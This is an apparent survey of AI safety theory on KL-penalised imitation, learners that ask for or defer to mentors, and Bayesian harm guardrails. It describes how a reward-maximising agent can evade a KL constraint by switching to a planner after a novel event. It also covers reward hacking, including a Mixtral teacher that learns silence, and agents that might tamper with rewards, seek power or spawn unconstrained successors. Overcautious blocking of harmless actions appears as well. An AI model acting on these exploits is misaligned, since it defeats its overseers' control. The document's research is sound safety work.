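A filter needs a way to recognise bad outputs. Developers can avoid defining "bad" by training one model to imitate people they trust and using it to constrain a second system. The second system maximises a reward but is penalised for actions to which the imitator assigns low probability. Companies have trained chatbots this way. The imitator is a model of human text, and the reward comes from a *reward model* trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the system may exploit errors in the reward model.

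### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

This is Q's average regret against P, in bits, when the outcomes come from P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

Suppose the trusted people never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little data on them to rule this out and gives pressing a probability of 1 per cent. Then KL(people‖imitator) is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, so the imitator is very good by this measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has KL(agent‖imitator) = 0. But it presses the button 1 per cent of the time, which the people never do, so KL(agent‖people) is infinite. Even for an agent that always presses the button, KL(agent‖imitator) is only log₂ 100, or about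 6.6 bits.

Safety depends on KL(agent‖people), but imitation learning controls KL(people‖imitator). *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that KL(people‖imitator) shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The regret bound for the universal prior also limits only KL(people‖imitator).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the best policy for an agent that maximises its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the imitator. This policy multiplies the imitator's probability for each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales. An output with probability zero stays at zero, but a small probability can become large. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds by about 22,000, so if pressing the button earns that unit, the probability of pressing it rises from 1 per cent to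 99.6 per cent.

### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for a planner

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem persists even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator is Solomonoff's mixture, written ξ, after it has observed a long history h in which trusted people chose the actions. An agent then takes over. A utility function U scores complete histories from 0 to 1, and a policy's value is its expected score under ξ. The divergence is measured over all the agent's remaining actions, using the observations that make it largest.

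An *event* E is a set of histories, such as those after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises these histories. Suppose E now happens for the first time. The theorem says that for any value v below the best achievable, some policy has a value above v and a divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits,

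where ξ(h) is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes's rule and a few conditional statements.

The proof builds a slightly altered copy of every model of the people:

1. Write a planner that searches for a policy with a value above v. A program cannot approach a policy's value from below, but it can approach the value multiplied by ξ(h). The planner therefore stops when its estimate of that product exceeds v·ξ(h), which is why it needs this number.
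2. Take any program s that models the people. Write a program s′ that runs s until E has happened and runs the planner from then on. It needs at most Δ more bits than s.
3. The prior weight of s′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. Before E, both programs give the same probability to every action, so the data cannot change this ratio.
4. Do the same for every program in the mixture. Together, the altered programs have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight.
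5. After E, they all predict the planner's actions. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the planner gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is at most Δ however long the sequence is, and so is the divergence.

Suppose Δ is 100 bits. If the altered programs have only the minimum weight, the imitator will act on them about once in 10^30 cases, so the imitator is harmless by itself. But an agent that seeks reward can choose the planner's policy for a one-off penalty of 100 bits, which averages 0.0001 bits per action over a million actions. If each *nat* (the unit for logarithms to base e, 1.44 bits) reduces reward by 0.1 units, switching reduces it by 6.9 units. An agent that gains 0.01 units per step by switching recovers this in about 700 steps. It can also wait for a suitable event before switching, because it incurs no penalty while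 it imitates.

The term K(v·ξ(h)) can be kept small even though ξ(h) is a tiny number with a complicated expansion, because v is free and can be chosen to make the product a round binary number. If the mixture's total log loss on the history is a billion bits, specifying the size of the product takes about 41 bits plus a constant, and seven more bits bring v within 1 per cent of the best value. Cohen and colleagues describe the bound as independent of the amount of training data. Strictly speaking, this term can grow with the history, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the total loss.

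Limiting *total variation distance* instead of KL divergence could be worse, because it restricts how much probability an agent can move but not which actions receive it. With a limit of 2 per cent, an agent could take a catastrophic action 1 per cent of the time even if the imitator were perfect and gave that action probability zero. A finite KL limit would rule this out.

### Simple events still to come

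Each event that happens leaves the altered programs one less untested place to switch, so more experience should help, but there are always simple events still to come. The event "step T has arrived" happens only once, and its complexity is K(T) plus a constant. After t steps, the simplest event still to come is therefore no more complex than the simplest number from t onwards, up to a constant. The complexity of that number also limited Solomonoff's confidence in an endless run of ones, and it grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a billion steps, step 2^40 is still ahead and takes very few bits to describe.

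If developers loosen the KL limit as data accumulate, on any computable schedule that grows without bound, the limit will eventually exceed the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison is a little generous to the theorem, because the proof counts merely reaching a new time step as a new event. Step 2^40 may be an ordinary moment, when no sensible person would expect a colleague to start behaving differently, but the ideal imitator gives some weight to that possibility because no data have tested it.

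### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in the version trained only to predict text. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated from 0 to 1 how positive it sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the imitator, so the agent's divergence from it was zero if the agent wrote the teacher's lines as Mixtral would.

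A fixed penalty per token did not work well. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

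With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used little more. The teacher also used part of the budget on a single switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small to make that switch or guarantee silence, but the teacher still used almost all of it on empty lines, with moderate success.

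GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

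The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens but kept the same total divergence budgets. Although this halved the divergence allowed per token, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

If an agent with a budget of 10 nats always behaves in a certain way, the imitator must behave that way in at least one in e^10 (about 22,000) cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from the people being imitated than from the imitator. This is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations, and web text has other sources of empty replies, such as blank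 forms and broken transcripts.

The researchers do not present the experiment as a direct test of the theorem, because both Mixtral and the training were too weak. It did show an agent diverting an imitator into a simple pattern that then sustained itself. The theorem also uses the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. The experiment did not show this, because silence is a simple policy whether or not it earns the most reward. The researchers call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

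### Trained networks as imitators

The theorem assumes an imitator that never rules out a short program. Language models are not explicitly Bayesian, but their training minimises the same log loss, and random networks favour simple functions. Three papers from late 2026 report patterns in trained models that resemble parts of the mechanism:

- *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined answers to competition mathematics problems. The base model's own confidence almost suffices to find the places where reinforcement learning changed its predictions most. On the best measure, a heavily changed position ranked above another position up to 98 per cent of the time.
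- *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found the largest divergence per token at the start of an answer, where training had made certain opening words more likely. This resembles the one-off cost of switching.
- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent's individual actions remained plausible to the base model, with an average surprise of 12.20 compared with 10.25 for the base model's own actions. A check on single actions could therefore miss a change in the overall strategy.

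In the first two cases, however, the training aimed to make models better at mathematics, and none of the three papers tests what happens after an unprecedented event. The papers make it more plausible that a small, well-placed divergence can redirect a model, but they do not show that the redirection is harmful.

Computing time is a more serious difference between the ideal and real imitators. The altered programs in the proof contain a planner that searches for nearly optimal policies, and a network with a fixed amount of computation per token cannot run such a search. If the agent plans much better than its imitator can, the imitator may assign the agent's best plans far less probability than the theorem guarantees. The imitator's limited computation does not protect against exploits that need no planning, such as silence.

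### When high reward is dangerous

The theorem implies only that the agent can get nearly the best score, which would be good news if U captured what people want. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that receives its rewards as observations and could secure them permanently by taking control of whatever delivers them. They find it fairly plausible that only such unsafe strategies would keep the reward near its maximum forever. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, likewise cite arguments that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would tamper with its reward or seek power. These arguments concern agents more capable than the one in the Mixtral experiment and do not apply to every reward.

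The form of the reward also affects the bound. If the agent observes its rewards, a very short program can add them up, so K(U) is small. But a chatbot usually does not observe its reward, so U must include the reward model, which may have billions of weights. K(U) could then be billions of bits, and we would learn almost nothing from the bound. A policy that exploits the reward model might still be simple, but we would have to find such a policy to know.

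*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies another way KL penalties can fail, which depends on how often the reward model makes huge errors. Suppose one answer in a trillion mistakenly gets a reward of a million. An agent that gives such answers one time in 100,000 raises its average reward by 10 while adding only about 0.00015 nats of KL divergence, and it becomes no more useful. This can happen when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. If errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can instead make the answers arbitrarily good.

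The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared mostly light-tailed. If an agent used the best adversarial text they found for one of them 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the base policy would rise by 13.35 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03. They add that real errors are probably not independent of quality. Bounding the reward prevents the failure they describe, but not the one in the theorem, where U never exceeds 1.

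### What a tight penalty costs

Keeping the planner out would require a total budget below Δ for the agent's whole lifetime. Even an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 100,000 tokens. That is 144 bits, more than the 100 bits in the example above. The problem is therefore greater for agents that run for a long time than for chatbots that start afresh with each conversation.

Ordinary penalties do not reliably prevent *reward hacking*, which is earning a high reward in an unintended way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from one language model and evaluated it with a stronger one. They tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. In this evaluation, they found reward hacking at every weight, similar to what they found with no penalty.

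A heavier penalty can also suppress useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing reward hacking. A penalty weight of 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty keeps the model's mixture of good and bad answers close to the base model's, which helps only if training would otherwise produce a worse mixture.

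Partly for such reasons, some developers have dropped the KL penalty. The 2025 conference version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues says that all cutting-edge language models are trained with it, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites recent models trained without it on tasks where fixed rules determine the reward. Its own method steers training away from solutions where a small change in the weights sharply changes the reward, and it outperformed a KL penalty in the paper's experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found the penalty unnecessary once the reward model gave cautious scores to unfamiliar answers. Neither method comes with a guarantee for unprecedented events. The theorem is now better read as a limit on what the penalty could achieve,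 since companies do not use it to train every model.

Cohen and colleagues accept that even staying close to the people themselves could limit an agent's superhuman performance. In a LessWrong discussion of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another answered that regularisation might extend to new situations as well as reward does. A third thought that reward extends further, since a person can recognise that malaria has been cured without recognising the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty but replace the Bayesian imitator with one that asks for help when it is unsure what the people would do.

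## Learners that ask, abstain or defer

A learner that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask. The rule matters most when some mistakes are permanent, because the learner cannot discover the dangerous actions by trying them. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two possible environments. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at each step, while a single use of action b ends all future reward. In the other, the actions are swapped, so an agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe first move.

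In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and point out that most regret guarantees avoid it. Some assume that every mistake is reversible or that the agent periodically starts over. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached.

### Why a thorough explorer comes to harm

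An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. In every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, the agent must then try every computable course of action, of any finite length, infinitely often. For a single action, such as pressing a button, the proof goes as follows:

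1. Suppose the agent presses the button n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until press n + 1 and gives maximal reward forever after it. This environment is computable, so the agent must become optimal there too.
3. The agent never makes press n + 1, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it is always one press away from permanent maximal reward and never takes it, so it is not optimal there.

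If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. The only alternative is that the agent at some point loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because a person or machine with normal abilities in the real world nearly always has such opportunities. They concede that destruction could become inaccessible for other reasons, so this outcome is less alarming than the term suggests.

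The trouble comes from requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, which means it must not ignore any possibility, however improbable. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

AIXI can leave such questions open. In a simplified example, a safe action always earns 1/2. A second action earns 0 until it switches, at an unknown step, to earning 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it without success at step 100, the probability it assigns to the switch never happening rises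 to 102/103, and another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops exploring, even though the second action might start earning 1 at the next step.

Cohen and colleagues propose that a mentor should do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero.

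### Acting only where the models agree

A learner that only imitates faces a similar choice between acting and asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a learner with a prior over models of a demonstrator, the person it imitates. Nothing ever resets, and the learner has no separate training period. At each step:

1. The learner lists its leading models. A model qualifies if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
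2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and with the probability left over it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one leading model gives "left" a probability of 70 per cent and "right" 30 per cent, while another gives each 50 per cent. The learner then has a 50 per cent chance of going left, a 30 per cent chance of going right and a 20 per cent chance of asking. If the models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

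Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The probability of a yes is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and question. The learner is not given these 12 probabilities, so it has 3¹² = 531,441 models. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

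With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients want a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the learner asked for help with about 4 per cent of their requests. It could also be very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 22 per cent. Other leading models ranged from 11 to 44 per cent, so the learner used the lowest figure, 11 per cent.

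The safety guarantee is strongest for actions the demonstrator would never take. The true model gives such an action probability zero, so as long as that model is on the list, the lowest probability is zero and the learner never takes the action. The chance that the true model ever drops off the list is at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. In the example, this bound is about five in a billion.

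For events that are merely unlikely under the demonstrator, the guarantee is much weaker. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator, acting alone, would cause some bad event within t steps. The probability that the event happens under the learner while the true model stays on the list is at most about

t²s / (ln(t²s/p))³, where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³,

leaving out smaller terms. This tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the restaurant example, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the bound is informative only if p is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theoretical limit on asking is just as loose. The cubes of the learner's probabilities of asking must add up to no more than s, which would allow it to ask at every one of the 32,768 steps. The good results in the example are therefore evidence for the method that the theorems do not supply.

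Ordinary imitation limits KL(demonstrator‖imitator), whereas Cohen and colleagues limit KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the divergence that matters for safety. While the true model stays on the list, this divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so its average per step tends to zero. These results require the problem to be realizable and α to be well below w, but Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating w. A smaller α makes the learner safer but also makes it ask more often.

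### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

Keeping weights on every possible demonstrator is impractical for complex behaviour. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between inputs instead. Its *local generalisation* assumption is that a mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input, with a loss proportional to the distance between the two.

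In this model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these payoffs, so a low average risk per step does not guarantee a high chance of survival.

Local generalisation alone does not make the problem solvable. Suppose the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is correct. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, but its risk of causing a catastrophe rises to one in 20,000 in the middle. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and is wrong at about half the inputs there. It therefore makes roughly 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of one in 40,000, and its probability of surviving is about one in 77,000. The mentor is never at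 risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks at a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps, T, grows.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also comes from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm runs a standard online learner, trained on the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The online learner keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake. The fraction of steps on which the agent asks tends to zero, as does the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

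How fast they do so depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 1 asks 100,000 times over a million steps, and its extra risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. With n = 10, it asks about 720,000 times and the extra risk is still 52 per cent. Inputs such as camera images have far more dimensions, unless a good representation reduces them to a few.

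In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that crashes early is still charged for the reward it loses, even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. Both the shortfall and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier guarantee of this kind covered infinitely many states. Covering them matters because a real agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice.

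### Doing nothing when nobody can help

A mentor for every deployed system may be too expensive, so Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Acting means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

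Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every option. If the average distance from the familiar inputs is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions, then for some reward functions, trying an option even once without considering the distance has an infinite expected loss.

Caution does not help if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything it knows, and the reward can fall by 1 for each unit of distance. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that never acts misses out on a total reward of 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that acts even once loses 999 in the second, so no way of exploring keeps the loss small in both cases.

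Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, T, so it is about 13.8 for a million rounds. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and keeps acting in a cell until the results show that acting there is harmful. Its average regret tends to zero for any fixed distribution of independent inputs. In n dimensions, the total regret has one part that grows like T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and another from rewards missed outside the region. For a million rounds, the first part is about 10,000 in one dimension and 316,000 in ten.

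The guarantee allows mistakes inside the trusted region. Since the region grows with the number of rounds, the guarantee allows larger single losses in longer deployments. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, because enough later rounds can always make up for it. The model therefore does not cover permanent harms such as a fatal accident. It also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which suits a diagnostic tool better than a car in moving traffic.

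### Handing over control until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can outperform a mentor without ever testing an action the mentor avoids. The agent considers finitely many hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor, and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold. It samples one hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor sometimes takes that action in the same state. Otherwise the mentor acts for that step.

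The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking a best action in every state. The agent then approaches the best possible reward, even if the mentor usually does much worse. If the agent plans over a horizon of h steps, its average regret is of order h^(−1/4) and it hands over control about h^(1/4) times. For 100 million steps, the regret would be 0.01, with about 100 handovers. But the full bound also grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes the best action one time in ten, the other factors multiply the bound by at least 70, apart from an unspecified constant, so it is uninformative for horizons shorter than tens of millions of steps.

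Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, remove the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. Their agent collects its most probable models of the environment until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, say 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It hands control to a mentor if it estimates that the mentor might do considerably better, or if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and handovers become rare.

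Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events that a program can recognise, such as a certain kind of accident. For any such event E:

1. Take a model that is identical to the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
2. Before E, the two make the same predictions, so the data never change the ratio of their weights.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the altered model probably stays among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero.
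4. The agent therefore chooses a policy that does not cause E, or hands over if there is none with a positive worst-case value.

Similar altered copies made an unsafe planner possible in the failure of KL-constrained imitation, but here they keep the agent cautious, even if its designers never thought of E. However, the required pessimism can be extreme. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the altered copy needs ten more bits, β must be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

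One of their examples shows how narrow the guarantee is. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer is therefore certain to conclude eventually, with 99 per cent confidence, that the choices do not come from a fair coin. That conclusion is an unprecedented event, which a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably will not cause. Both results can hold only if a choice by the mentor usually supplies the last piece of evidence. So the agent can take all but the last step towards an event, then defer to a mentor who takes that step.

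### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler pessimistic agent in April 2026. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Steady good rewards gradually convince the agent that familiar situations are safe. It cannot rule out −L in a new kind of situation, and it has little to gain by taking the risk.

The agent is a version of AIXI, but if the expected value of its best policy falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Let p be the probability that all future rewards will be −L. The expected value is then at most

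1 × (1 − p) − L × p = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which is −1 or less whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). For an event E that has just happened for the first time, p cannot be very small. Altered models that give −L from E onwards again keep their share of the posterior until E happens. That share is at least about 2^(−K(E)), where K(E) is the complexity of E.

It follows that if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C), for a constant C that depends on the universal machine, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. A larger L also delays the agent after the mentors have set a precedent. If L is 1,000 times the threshold, E must have happened 36 times before the agent will cause it.

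A dogmatic prior also relies on a belief in permanent punishment, which keeps AIXI on a bad policy. In this case the designers want the belief to deter the agent from exploring, and mentors explore instead. At step t, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. For any ε > 0, the number of the first T steps at which the agent falls short of its best mentor by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Cohen and Hutter had not proved such a rate, and their safety bound also depended on the complexity of the environment.

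The share of time under mentor control falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, it is about 70 per cent around step one million, 26 per cent around step one billion and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

### How the cost grows with the complexity of the event

Besides these planned periods, the agent hands over whenever its expected value is too low. Over its whole lifetime, the expected number of these safety handovers is at most

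L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. To exclude an event of complexity K(E), L must be at least 2^(K(E)+C), so each extra bit doubles the bound. The table assumes that γ is 0.99, that w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and, optimistically, that C is zero.

| K(E) in bits | Smallest L | Limit on safety handovers | Time at one handover a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.1 × 10⁷ | 2.2 years |
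| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2,300 years |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 2.4 million years |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 trillion years |

The true number could be far below the limit, but it does grow rapidly. The trivial event "a step takes place" happens for the t-th time at step t, so by the same safety theorem, the agent cannot act for itself until t × (log₂(t + 1))² exceeds L, up to a constant factor. Mentors must therefore handle about the first 6,500 steps for L = 2²⁰, and about the first 700 billion for L = 2⁵⁰.

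Fifty bits are about six characters of text, and a program that recognises a serious accident from an agent's observations would probably be much longer. If it were 125 bytes long, L would have to be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee covers events that nobody has described, but designers cannot calculate K(E) for such events, so they cannot tell whether their L is large enough.

A large L also weakens the performance guarantee. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), and the total can never exceed T. With L = 2²⁰, the bound is therefore uninformative for about the first 3 × 10³⁸ steps.

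### What else the caution costs

These figures describe an ideal agent that, like AIXI, is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter's method can be restricted to events that a program recognises quickly, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect the resulting algorithm to be very slow. They suggest training neural networks to be pessimistic in a similar way, if the networks approximate the universal prior well enough. The evidence that they do is still incomplete, and a practical version would need experiments to show whether any value of L leaves an agent both useful and safe.

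The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike. If curing a disease would take abilities that its mentors lack, the cure is an unprecedented event, and a large enough L prevents the agent from bringing it about. Kosoy's agent has more freedom, since it can consistently choose what its mentor does only occasionally, but it too avoids actions that the mentor never takes. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that the mentors are safe, but this would move much of the safety problem from the agent to the mentor.

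The mentors have to act safely themselves, but they do not have to spot and veto every dangerous plan. They may avoid some complicated disasters without ever recognising them as disasters. However, they must act safely even in situations that the agent has created, as the coin example suggests. Similarly, a surgeon who never makes a fatal mistake in their own operations might still lose a patient after taking over halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

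Handing control to a mentor may also come too late. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent could create a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who overrides the original might be unable to stop the successor. If "starts another agent" has a short enough description and no mentor has ever done it, the safety theorem rules out the agent doing it before a mentor does. But mentors who write and run software for their work may start other agents themselves. The theorem would then protect only against a narrower event, such as starting an agent that lacks the handcuffs, and a program that recognises this event could be much longer.

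## Predictors trained to match a Bayesian posterior

The agents that ask for help both predict and act, so they must be cautious enough to limit their own pursuit of reward. A designer can instead split the two jobs between a system that proposes actions and a predictor that only estimates how likely each action is to cause harm. Any action too likely to cause harm is then blocked. This is safe only if the estimates are accurate and the predictor has no incentive to distort them.

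### A bound on harm from cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to put an upper limit on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They assume that one of the candidate theories is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can give too low a figure, because the wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. If the highest estimate is used instead, the true probability cannot be higher, but one far-fetched theory can block every action. They therefore take the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

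Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and under them an action has a 0.1, 2 and 60 per cent chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is 0.87 per cent. As in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation method, the guardrail lists a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. With α = 0.05, the third theory is excluded, and the guardrail's estimate is 2 per cent, the highest among the listed theories. With α = 0.005, the third theory is included and the estimate is 60 per cent.

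If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the harm from any action at any step:

1. When the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior weight does not increase on average.
2. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, which is more than α.
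3. All the weights together add up to 1, so any theory with a weight above α is on the list. The highest estimate on the list is therefore at least the true theory's estimate.

The data need not be independent, but the true theory must be among countably many candidates, and the guardrail requires the exact posterior. For independent data, a simpler rule eventually works. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the most weight, any theory with a higher product must predict more harm than the true theory does. Bengio and colleagues give no general limit on how much data this takes.

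The drawback is overcaution. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. The list will then include altered copies of the true theory that predict disaster after some unprecedented event, and the guardrail will block harmless actions that would cause the event. Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

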